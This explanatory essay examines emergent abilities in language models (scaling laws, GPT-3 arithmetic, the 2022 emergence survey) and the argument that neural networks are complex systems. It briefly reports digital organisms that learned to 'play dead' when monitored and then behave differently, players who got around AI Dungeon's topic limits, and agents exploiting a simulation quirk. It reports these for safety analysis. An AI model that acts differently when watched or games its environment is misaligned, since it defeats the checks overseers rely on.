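# Emergent capabilities in neural networks as evidence for a complex-systems view of AI safety

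## Scaling, emergence and the abilities that were not predicted

In machine learning, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger models have. The phrase came into wide use in 2022. Researchers building ever larger language models (programs that learn to continue a text) had noticed that performance on certain skills, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed near zero through repeated increases in size and then rose steeply. No one had forecast which skills would improve this way, or at what size.

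Some people who work on AI safety took the finding as a sign that neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour engineers cannot in practice work out by studying the components one at a time. Critics replied that the steep rises come from the way researchers score the tests. Others objected that emergence in complexity science means the appearance of system-wide properties that allow a new and shorter description of the system, not a steep rise. They are all arguing over much the same experiments, mostly from 2020 to 2022, and they disagree partly about the meaning of "emergence", a word philosophers had been using for well over a century.

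### Loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. Training reduces the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. A model that always gave the true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. No model reaches zero on real text, because the next token can't always be predicted from the text before it.

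Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), and the compute (C), which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the run performs. For ordinary language models, C is roughly 6ND.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links the loss to these numbers. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind DeepMind's model Chinchilla:

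L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having a finite amount of text. Both penalties shrink as power laws. If α were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in parameters would halve the first penalty. To find the five constants, the Chinchilla researchers trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, recorded the final loss of each, and fitted the formula to these losses using a measure of error that limits the influence of outliers.

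The formula helps a laboratory divide a fixed compute budget C between parameters and training text. Since D = C/(6N), a larger model must train on fewer tokens, so increasing N lowers one penalty and raises the other. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives the best size, which grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the fitted α and β are nearly equal. The exponent is therefore close to one half, so parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and the best ratio between them hardly changes from small runs to large ones.

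Loss falls smoothly with scale, but forecasts of it are not exact. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs that used less compute and tested how well it forecast the loss of runs that used more. The forecasts got worse as the gap in compute widened. When people in this debate call the loss "predictable", they mean that it falls along a regular curve that is good enough to plan by.

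### GPT-3 and three-digit addition

People want language models that can translate, program or answer questions, and the loss is at best an indirect guide to how well a model does any of these. Researchers therefore also test models on downstream tasks, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark may require exact answers or be multiple choice, and a model that guesses at random among four options will score about 25%.

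Before 2020, researchers usually got a model to do such a task by training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and tested it without this extra training. In few-shot prompting, the tester writes solved examples into the model's input, typically 10 to 100 of them, adds a new problem, and lets the model continue the text. One-shot prompting allows a single example, and zero-shot prompting allows only an instruction. The parameters do not change in any of the three, so the model can use only what it learned from predicting text and the instructions or examples in its input.

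Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same general design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave each of them ten kinds of arithmetic problem. For every kind they generated 2,000 random problems, and they accepted only the exact answer. The scores for addition, with fifty solved examples in the prompt, were these:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
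|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The number of parameters grows more than fiftyfold across the first six models, but accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1%. The next model, with double the parameters, reaches about 8%, and the largest reaches about 80%. Two-digit addition follows a similar pattern but begins to improve at a smaller model size. Accuracy is lower on longer sums, with the largest model solving about a quarter of the four-digit problems and about a tenth of the five-digit ones.

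The step to the last row, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, is a thirteenfold increase with no model in between, whereas the earlier steps are doublings or triplings. The figures show that the skill went from mostly absent to mostly present somewhere in that gap, but not how steeply it rose. The score also depends on the prompt. The 175-billion-parameter model got 65.5% of the three-digit additions right when given one example and 34.2% when given none.

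To check whether the largest model had simply memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit test problems, written in two common forms. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation. The search is stronger evidence against memorisation, because faulty recall could also produce near misses.

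On most tasks, unlike arithmetic, Brown and colleagues saw GPT-3 improve fairly smoothly with size. In the easier of their anagram tests, where the first two and last two letters of a word stay in place, the eight models scored 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 13%, 19%, 26% and 40%, from smallest to largest.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) also examined models from the GPT-3 family, but measured the loss on the correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. This loss improved smoothly with model size for arithmetic and for a simple factual question. Yet the paper also describes "phases of learning". When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models put no significant probability on the right names. Larger models recognised that the question called for a president but favoured George Washington both times. Only the largest distinguished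 the two questions. So in 2020 the paper had already described the same kind of behaviour accurately as both smooth and stepwise.

### Predictable in general, unpredictable in particular

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats this contrast as a policy problem. Loss falls regularly with scale, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on many tasks, so a bigger model is a fairly safe investment and developers have good reason to build one. But they do not know in advance which specific things it will be able to do, including harmful things that tests on smaller models would not have shown.

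Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model's overall loss can fall smoothly while its performance on a particular task changes abruptly, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model might output. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Addition problems, for example, make up a minute share of ordinary text, so a model could go from failing at them to mastering them with almost no change in its average loss. This doesn't explain why any particular skill should appear abruptly, and Ganguli and colleagues say that when and why this happens is unclear.

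The paper gives two examples besides GPT-3's addition, and the first is stronger. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from history to law and mathematics, on which guessing earns 25%. Small versions of DeepMind's model Gopher scored under 30%, while the full version, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%, a large gain in ability. The second example concerns Google models that write short computer programs. When the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The curve does bend there, but 13% is still a low score, so this is weak evidence that an ability arrived suddenly.

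Ganguli and colleagues describe a second way in which a model can surprise its developers. A language model accepts any text as input, so it may have skills that no one discovers until someone types the right thing. The makers of the game AI Dungeon, for example, had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. Better forecasts from smaller models would not fully solve this problem, because developers can be unaware of abilities that a model already has.

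### The 2022 survey that fixed the term

The term "emergent abilities" caught on after Wei, Tay and colleagues collected the scattered cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They define an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not, and conclude from this that no one could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. This is correct as far as it goes, because a score at chance gives no hint of the scale at which it will start to rise. But some other measurement of the same small models might have given a hint, and the definition does not exclude this.

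The typical graph of an emergent ability plots a model's score against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Scores stay at chance until compute reaches some threshold, then climb well above chance. Wei and colleagues called this change a phase transition, a physics term for a sharp qualitative change in a system as one quantity varies, as when water freezes.

They trained no new models. They took published results for five families of language model (GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla) and showed eight few-shot tasks with curves of this shape. Among these were arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, turning phonetic spelling back into ordinary spelling, and MMLU. They also counted methods as emergent if the method does nothing for small models, or harms them, and helps large ones. An example is chain-of-thought prompting,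 in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Some of the thresholds they list:

| Ability or method | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
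| Truthful answers to questions that invite a falsehood | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word keeps its meaning between two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Writing out intermediate steps in 8-digit addition, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

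The gaps between neighbouring models are wide here too. Gopher goes from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, and Chinchilla from 7.1 billion to 70 billion. Each threshold in this table is the size of the smallest model that met the criterion, so the true turning point could lie anywhere between that size and the next smaller one tested.

The row for Word in Context, a test of word meaning, is the most instructive because experts had drawn a conclusion from the flat part of the curve. GPT-3 did no better than chance at its largest size. Brown and colleagues suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then scaled PaLM, which like GPT-3 reads in one direction only, from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and the score rose well above chance, so more scale was enough without the redesign. This is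 a single case, but it shows that competent people can draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence available below a threshold.

To see how common such abrupt curves are, two of the survey's authors sorted by hand the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection with contributions from many research groups. Performance rose smoothly on nearly sixty tasks. Twenty-five tasks first rose above chance with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model, and at least as many again with PaLM. On others, every model still performed near chance, and about forty fitted no class, often because the data were too noisy. Wei and colleagues concede that "near-random" leaves room for judgment. They found no clear pattern in which types of task jump. Arithmetic, a prominent example of emergence, had a relatively low proportion of emergent tasks, and performance on several simple arithmetic tests rose smoothly. Abrupt curves are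 therefore frequent, but they are not the rule, even within a given kind of skill.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how a model is built and trained, so a finding that small models lack an ability applies only to small models made the same way. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and architectural details as possible reasons. Extra training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models of 68 billion parameters or more, but soon afterwards another group got a similar effect with 11 billion. Thresholds have since fallen much further. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them specially trained for arithmetic. A GPT-3 model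 of about that size solved fewer than one in a hundred three-digit sums, though the two sets of problems are not identical.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had few explanations. A task that needs several steps in sequence may need a network with at least that many layers, and a test of knowledge may need enough parameters to store the facts. Scoring may also play a part, because if only a perfect answer counts, steady progress on the parts of a long answer doesn't show until the model gets them all right together. To check this, they measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped. In all six, the loss was already improving in small models whose official scores were still at chance.

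They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring is an incomplete explanation at best. Three of their tasks allowed partial credit, and on those the abrupt rise appeared under every metric that BIG-Bench supplied. It also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be completely right. A year later, critics based their case mainly on the scoring rule, and the question has not been settled since. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the abilities as appearing abruptly at a certain scale, but also asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer metric shows it growing continuously. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces the abilities as sudden, then reports in the next paragraph that this is disputed.

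### Emergence before language models

In 1875 the English philosopher and critic George Henry Lewes distinguished "resultants" from "emergents". A resultant is the sum or difference of the forces that produce it, and each contribution can be traced, as when two people push a cart. An emergent comes from unlike things acting together, and it can't be derived by adding or subtracting the components. In the 1920s, British philosophers including C. D. Broad developed the idea into a doctrine about life and mind.

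Wei and colleagues trace their use of "emergence" to *More Is Different*, an article in *Science* by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson was arguing against colleagues who thought that only the study of fundamental laws was fundamental science. He fully accepts reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same basic laws, but rejects the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knows those laws could start from them and rebuild the world. He argues that the behavior of large collections of particles can't be extrapolated from that of a few particles, and that each new level of complexity requires its own concepts and research.

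Anderson's main example is the loss of symmetry as things get bigger. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and it turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. Averaged over these flips, it has no preferred direction, as the symmetry of the underlying laws would suggest. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly, or too slowly to observe. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, never flips and stays either left-handed or right-handed. The underlying laws are still symmetric, but the molecule no longer shows that symmetry. Anderson adds that in the limit of very large systems, such changes become mathematically sharp. These are phase transitions, the term Wei and colleagues borrowed. Superconductivity (the loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperature) shows how hard it can be in practice to explain large-scale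 behavior from known laws. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it, but doing so still took them thirty years.

People who cite Anderson against component analysis, the study of a system through its separate parts, tend to omit that he calls analysis from whole down to parts fruitful. His example is the reduction of genetics to biochemistry. He expects the reverse process, synthesis from parts up to whole, to be "all but impossible".

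Philosophers have since distinguished several kinds of emergence. According to *Emergent Properties*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, an emergent thing depends on its parts but is also to some degree autonomous from them, and philosophers disagree about the degree. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if no one could deduce it from the lower-level facts even in principle, and thinks that consciousness is the only clear case. A weakly emergent phenomenon is merely unexpected, given the lower-level rules. His example is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, in which stable shapes form and travel across the grid. Few people would guess this from the rules, but it follows from them. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, defines weak emergence without reference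 to surprise. A property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the parts and their interactions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

Every output of a language model follows from its parameters and input by arithmetic that anyone with enough hardware can repeat, so explaining what the model does does not require strong emergence. Chalmers lists networks of simple units among the core examples of weak emergence. The open question is whether someone could study the parts of a network, combine what they learned, and predict what the whole will do without running it.

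### Five properties under one word

By 2022, "emergent" could mean several things when applied to a language model, and writers often switched between them. Wei and colleagues call few-shot abilities unpredictable because they do not follow from smaller models' scores, but also for the separate reason that training did not explicitly include the tasks. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found the term used both for sudden or surprising jumps and for capacities that no one had explicitly trained. The term is similarly unsettled in physics. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines it by novelty, meaning a property of the whole that the parts lack, and observes that no one has established whether unpredictability, irreducibility or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

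It helps to separate five claims that someone might be making about an ability:

1. It is new at scale. Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which is all that the definition by Wei and colleagues requires. The claim holds relative to a family of models and a way of training them.
2. It appears sharply. This is a claim about the slope of a curve, so it depends on what the axes measure and on how closely the tested models are spaced.
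3. It was not predicted. This is a claim about forecasters and the methods they had at a certain date. Better methods can make it false for the next model.
4. It was not trained for. No one set the task as a goal of training, although examples of it may well occur in the training text. Much of what GPT-3 did in few-shot tests fits this description, including the anagrams on which it improved so gradually.
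5. It cannot be derived from the parts. For a neural network this means that, in practice, studying the components in isolation does not reveal the ability.

None of these properties guarantees the others. Water freezes suddenly, but at a known temperature. A liquid flows although no single molecule does, and physicists can describe the flow by pressure and density without any sudden change. GPT-3 set a record on a trivia benchmark without special training for it, but performance had improved smoothly enough with scale that Wei and colleagues said the ability need not count as emergent. A person could also fail to foresee an ability that careful study of a smaller network would have revealed. The argument for treating neural networks as complex systems needs the fifth property, but most of the measurements from 2020 to 2022 concern the first two.

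## The case that unpredicted abilities make neural networks complex systems

Some AI safety researchers hold that a person could study every component of a large neural network separately and still not know what the network can do. This view took shape in Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning lab at the University of California, Berkeley, where Dan Hendrycks was a doctoral student. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which Steinhardt co-authored, included several elements of the view in a list of research problems for the field. Steinhardt then argued in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) that AI systems change qualitatively as they grow. His later post *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023) applies the idea to safety and credits Hendrycks as an early proponent. Hendrycks has since given the fullest version in a textbook,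 *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.

None of these works numbers the steps, but together they make roughly this argument:

1. As neural networks grow, they gain abilities that no one predicted.
2. Unpredicted abilities of this kind are a hallmark of complex systems, such as ant colonies, economies and brains.
3. Neural networks have the other hallmarks too, so they are complex systems.
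4. No one can, in practice, work out what a complex system will do by studying its components in isolation.
5. Therefore work on AI safety cannot rest on component analysis.

The conclusion can be read weakly, as saying that component analysis won't be enough by itself, or strongly, as saying that it won't help much. Hendrycks leans towards the strong reading in his textbook, where he calls the approach "of limited use" for neural networks. He and his colleagues are more hopeful about looking inside networks in the 2021 paper, where they suggest that researchers try to predict a model's capabilities from its weights (its learned parameters) alone. This only makes sense if a network's internals reveal a good deal about its behaviour.

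### Unpredicted abilities as a safety problem

Developers can make a model safe more easily if they know what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that knowing this used to be trivial, since a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, can do little except classify them. But GPT-3 learned arithmetic without being trained specifically for it. After the release of a model that links images with text, users found that they got much better synthetic pictures when their request included "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference to video-game graphics software.

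Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about abilities that would defeat the tests meant to find them. In one experiment, digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete) evolved to detect when someone was monitoring them, "play dead" during the check and behave differently afterwards. Volkswagen similarly built cars that cheated emissions tests, but its engineers did this on purpose, so the case shows only that evasion can benefit the evader. The organisms are the better precedent, because no one intended them to evade anything. The 2021 paper presents all this as an engineering problem, perhaps partly because, as Hendrycks later explained, much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

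The textbook explains why developers don't know what the training loss they choose will produce. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, and the model acquires other skills because they help with that. For example, some understanding of everyday events helps a model predict text about them. But nobody can work out the full list of helpful skills from the formula for the loss, and even experts did not foresee that predicting text would teach a model to produce drawings in text-based graphics formats.

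One of the textbook's examples of surprising behaviour is a game of hide-and-seek in which AI agents learned some tactics the researchers had never anticipated. The agents played in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders' only objective was to stay out of sight, and the seekers' was to spot them. At first the agents just fled and chased. Then the hiders learned to build forts from boxes and walls, and the seekers learned to push ramps up to the forts and climb in. The hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them in place. The seekers then learned to put a box next to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the arena, which a quirk in the simulated physics allowed. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

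Unlike a jump on a benchmark, box-surfing doesn't depend on how anyone scored the agents, so it is good evidence that simple objectives can lead to behaviour nobody foresaw. It is weaker evidence about scale, because the tactics came from longer training against improving opponents and did not require a larger network. The researchers also easily understood the tactics once they had appeared.

Steinhardt generalises the claim about scale. He starts from Anderson's *More Is Different* and uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" for only the sharp cases. In one sharp case, a small amount of uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, sustains a nuclear reaction. Specialised work also emerged with scale, but gradually. Nearly everyone in small populations had to farm or hunt, while larger, denser populations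 produced enough food for many people to do other work.

On this definition, an ability can be emergent even if it grew smoothly, so evidence against sharp jumps would not refute Steinhardt's main claim. But the definition then depends mostly on the word "qualitative", and he gives no test for when a change is qualitative.

Steinhardt offers four main examples from the history of AI. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from large collections of data. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Faster hardware made very deep networks practical. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples in the prompt. The last example is grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to answer unseen examples correctly, long after it has memorised the ones in its training data. Steinhardt dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He sees a problem for engineers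 who forecast by extending trends, because trends are breaking more and more often.

Four chosen cases can't establish a rate, and Steinhardt says his list probably suffers from selection and recency bias. Also, cheap storage and fast hardware changed what researchers could build, whereas few-shot learning and grokking are changes in what a network does. The shrinking gaps between the dates are therefore weak evidence of how often networks themselves will change as they grow.

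In *More Is Different for AI*, which summarises the series that includes his 2022 post, Steinhardt still says that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far, and that well-chosen experiments on current systems can teach researchers a lot about future ones. He calls this his biggest disagreement with people who reason about future AI mainly through philosophy. This view is compatible with unpredicted abilities if some properties carry over from small models to large ones and others do not, but researchers then need a way to tell which properties will carry over.

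### Why mechanism and statistics both fall short

The textbook describes two forms of component analysis and argues that neither works on complex systems. In the mechanistic form, a person takes a system apart, studies each piece, and then works out how each piece affects the next. This works well for a bicycle because the pedals pull the chain, the chain turns the wheels, and anyone who knows how fast the pedals turn can calculate the bicycle's speed. It also works for many ordinary computer programs, because a programmer can learn what each function does and then follow the order in which they are called.

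A box of gas has far too many particles for this, on the order of 10²³. Physicists use statistics instead. For a simple gas of N particles, each of mass m, in a container of volume V, the pressure is

P = N m⟨v²⟩ / 3V

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The formula contains nothing about any individual particle. It works because the particles are interchangeable and move almost independently, so that their differences average out.

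A mechanistic account needs interactions that follow a fixed, traceable order, and a statistical account needs components that are random and independent enough to average. Ecosystems, weather and human societies meet neither condition. They have too many components to follow one by one, and each component depends so much on the others that it may behave differently inside the system than alone.

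Hendrycks therefore gives a working definition of a complex system as one whose many interconnected components together show emergent features, which no one can in practice derive by analysing the components in isolation. By an emergent feature he means a striking property of the whole that no component has.

Hendrycks's standard example is an ant colony. A single ant has a short memory and reacts to touch and chemical signals. Ants meet more or less at random and exchange pheromones, and through these encounters the colony selects good nest sites, lays trails, and forms bridges out of hundreds of ants' bodies to cross gaps. Colonies have kept to the location of a food source or the path of an old trail for months, years or even decades, although an individual ant remembers for a few days at most. According to the textbook, a biologist could not have derived all this from studying one isolated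 ant, even in great detail. Averaging over ants would not reveal most of it either, though Hendrycks allows that researchers have observed some features, such as how many ants forage and how many patrol, as decisions of individual ants.

He then applies the same reasoning to a neural network that recognises cats. A component analysis would break the task into steps, such as finding the ears, the whiskers and the paws, and look for the neurons responsible for each. (A neuron, also called a node, is one of the network's simple computing units.) The task can partly be broken into steps, since layers near the input tend to detect edges, later layers detect shapes, and layers near the output combine the shapes. But Hendrycks says that researchers can't neatly assign an ear to one neuron, because all the neurons in a layer help detect each feature at that level. This rules out a simple mechanism,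 in which each part does one job. Averaging won't work either, because the network's ability to recognise a cat depends on the connections that training has built up between the neurons.

The cat example bears on component analysis much more directly than the benchmark scores do, because it concerns what researchers find when they examine a network's internals. It also reflects how far a young field had progressed at the time. Hendrycks writes that successes had been few and had taken huge efforts. One he describes is a circuit, a group of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation, which helps a language model complete "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the sentence. He doubts that such results will together explain a whole network, and has since criticised mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for circuits, more sharply. He argues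 in the textbook that even someone who understood each of a trillion neurons might not be able to combine the pieces into an understanding of the whole.

### Seven hallmarks of complexity

Scientists who study complex systems have no standard definition of them. They look instead for features that many such systems share, and the textbook selects seven:

| Hallmark | Meaning | Example outside AI |
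|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The whole has striking features that no component has | A hundred army ants walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands act as a colony |
| Feedback and nonlinearity | Effects loop back on their causes, and a small change can have a large effect | Wealth earns returns, which the owner invests again |
| Self-organisation | Order forms without central direction | Buyers and sellers arrive at a market price |
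| Self-organised criticality | The system keeps itself near a tipping point | One more grain of sand can set off an avalanche of any size |
| Distributed functionality | Components share tasks loosely, with no fixed assignment | A colony that loses a few foragers carries on as before |
| Scalable structure | Properties grow as a power of the system's size | Heavier species have higher metabolic rates, but not in proportion to their weight |
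| Adaptive behaviour | The system changes to keep working in new conditions | Honeybees fan their wings to cool an overheated hive |

Hendrycks argues that neural networks have all seven, though some fit much better than others.

His evidence of emergence in language models is the kind Wei and colleagues collected, such as three-digit arithmetic. He compares this to the army ants, but a hundred ants are part of a colony, so someone who watches them is studying part of the whole. A small language model isn't part of a large one. Developers train the two separately, and they may work differently inside. If the small model can't add, its score didn't indicate that the large model could, but someone who examined the large model's components might still have found signs of addition. Hendrycks and colleagues had already combined the two ideas in 2021, when they defined an emergent hazard as one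 that exists neither in smaller versions of a system nor in its constituent parts.

Neural networks are **nonlinear**. If each layer only multiplied its input x by a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, two layers would compute W₂(W₁x). This equals (W₂W₁)x, so one matrix could replace both layers and, by the same reasoning, the whole network. Real networks apply a nonlinear function σ between the layers, which gives W₂σ(W₁x), and in general no single matrix can compute this. Hendrycks says this makes networks more capable but also harder to analyse. He connects it with adversarial attacks, in which an attacker adds a little noise to a picture of a cat and the network confidently identifies something else, instead of becoming slightly less sure. Still, nonlinearity alone is weak evidence of complexity, because simple systems can also be nonlinear, such as a calculator that squares a number,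 and an engineer can explain every step of that calculation.

**Feedback** is harder to find in a trained network. Hendrycks mentions agents that change their environment and then react to the changes, and self-play, in which a system trains against itself, so it faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves. He also imagines a society that hands decisions to AI systems, finds that events now move too fast for people, and has to hand over more. These loops run through the training process or the outside world. An ordinary image classifier has no such loop while it classifies an image, because signals pass only from input to output.

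To show how feedback can ruin a forecast, the textbook uses the logistic map, a simple model of an animal population:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the most the environment can support, and r is the growth rate when resources are unlimited. At r = 3.2, two populations that start slightly different end up following the same pattern. Above about 3.57, the model can become chaotic, and then a tiny initial difference leads to very different populations later. Since nobody can measure the starting population exactly, long-range forecasts fail even though the rule is fully known. But this model has a single variable and no interacting components, so it isn't a complex system by Hendrycks's definition. A system can therefore be unpredictable without being complex, so failed predictions alone don't show that neural networks are complex systems.

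**Self-organisation** describes training well, because no one decides in advance what each part of the network will do. This is one reason engineers can't simply consult a design, as they could with a bicycle. Hendrycks grants, however, that training has some central control, since an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

The case for **self-organised criticality** is the weakest. Hendrycks cites a grokking experiment in which networks learned to fill in the blanks in tables of letters. Their accuracy on unseen blanks stayed near zero for 100,000 training steps and was near 100% by a million. From these figures alone, the rise could have taken up to 900,000 steps, so they don't establish how sudden it was. And a system with self-organised criticality keeps itself near a tipping point, as a sandpile does when each avalanche brings its slope back to the critical angle, but a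 network that passes a threshold once in training has not kept itself there.

As evidence of **scalable structure**, the textbook cites the power laws in the Chinchilla formula for loss and compares them with a law in biology by which an animal's metabolic rate grows as its body mass to the power ¾. An elephant five times heavier than a horse should have a metabolic rate about 3.3 times as high, since 5^¾ ≈ 3.3. Both laws are used for prediction, so the textbook treats both the predictability of a network's loss and the unpredictability of its abilities as signs of complexity. Hendrycks reconciles the two much as Ganguli and colleagues did, by arguing that the loss averages over many abilities, which smooths out their individual jumps. This explanation may well be right, but it depends on the jumps being real.

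Some networks show **adaptive behaviour**. Online models keep learning from new data as they encounter it. Hendrycks acknowledges that large language models do not, since their parameters stay fixed after training. But he counts few-shot prompting as adaptation, because the solved examples in the prompt change how the model answers.

**Distributed functionality** bears most directly on whether studying a system's components can explain how it works. In a coffee machine, one part grinds the beans and another froths the milk. In a complex system, each component contributes only part of any task, and there are more components than the task needs. Hendrycks calls these properties partial encoding and redundant encoding. Similarly, when 787 people guessed the weight of an ox at a village fair in 1906, the mean of their guesses was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox weighed. Few of the individual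 guessers were reliable, and removing any one guess would have barely changed the mean. According to Hendrycks's textbook, a feature of a neural network's input, such as an ear, will often activate many neurons, and a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated features. A researcher who studies one neuron at a time will therefore miss most of what the network is doing.

### Complexity in the system or in our understanding

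Neurons may be the wrong components to study. The textbook leaves room for this when it concedes that complexity can be a feature of our understanding of a system rather than of the system itself. Temperature and pressure are emergent properties of a gas, since no single molecule has them, but Hendrycks doesn't class a gas as complex, because physicists can derive both from the statistics of the molecules. It took them many decades to work out how, and until then a gas would have met his definition of a complex system.

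Superconductivity similarly seemed complex as long as physicists tried to explain it by the interactions of individual electrons. The theory of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explains it by electrons that form pairs. Hendrycks says that treating the pair as the basic component made superconductivity a conceptually simple phenomenon that component analysis can describe. Physicists had found a better unit for analyzing the same metal.

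Hendrycks concludes that systems lie on a spectrum according to how much information someone needs to predict them accurately at a given scale, and that predicting complex systems requires a great deal. He adds that researchers could still explain complex systems mechanistically if they understood them well enough.

This weakens the argument considerably. If a complex system is one whose behaviour no one can derive from its parts in practice, then the fourth step, that component analysis fails on complex systems, is true by definition. Whether neural networks are such systems is a factual question, and the answer may change as methods improve. Some researchers already work with units larger than the neuron, which the textbook calls features. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents something recognisable, such as "this is in Paris". If features let researchers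 derive how networks behave, as electron pairs let physicists explain superconductivity, networks would no longer be complex in Hendrycks's sense, even though they would still have all their surprising abilities.

The textbook nevertheless says that making AI safe is not like fixing a watch, which may be complicated but is not complex, because someone can fully understand its mechanism. Given the concession, this is best read as a claim about the present. It still matters in practice, because superconductivity took physicists thirty years to explain, and developers do not wait that long before they release a model. A safety plan that depends on a full account of a network's parts assumes that the account will arrive in time.

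### Are networks like traffic and markets?

In *Complex systems are hard to control*, Steinhardt similarly describes neural networks as complex adaptive systems, whose many components (here, weights and layers) adapt to their environment and change together over time. He names emergence and feedback loops as the two main hallmarks of such systems. Because of emergence, engineers can't trace a failure to an individual component. Because of feedback loops, a system may resist an intervention or respond to it disproportionately.

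He illustrates this with attempts at control that went wrong. A city builds highways to relieve congestion, the new roads attract more drivers, and the congestion gets worse. A central bank lowers interest rates to encourage growth, investors take bigger risks, and a bubble forms and bursts. (Steinhardt discloses that GPT-4 produced the examples.)

Engineers normally make things safe through reliability, redundancy and modularity (building a system from units that work independently). Steinhardt thinks modularity is almost impossible in complex systems because the parts keep influencing one another. Redundancy makes an aeroplane safer, but it also makes a complex system's behaviour harder to change. If a city closes one street, for example, the traffic moves to the next. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, so a researcher who disables one copy may see little effect.

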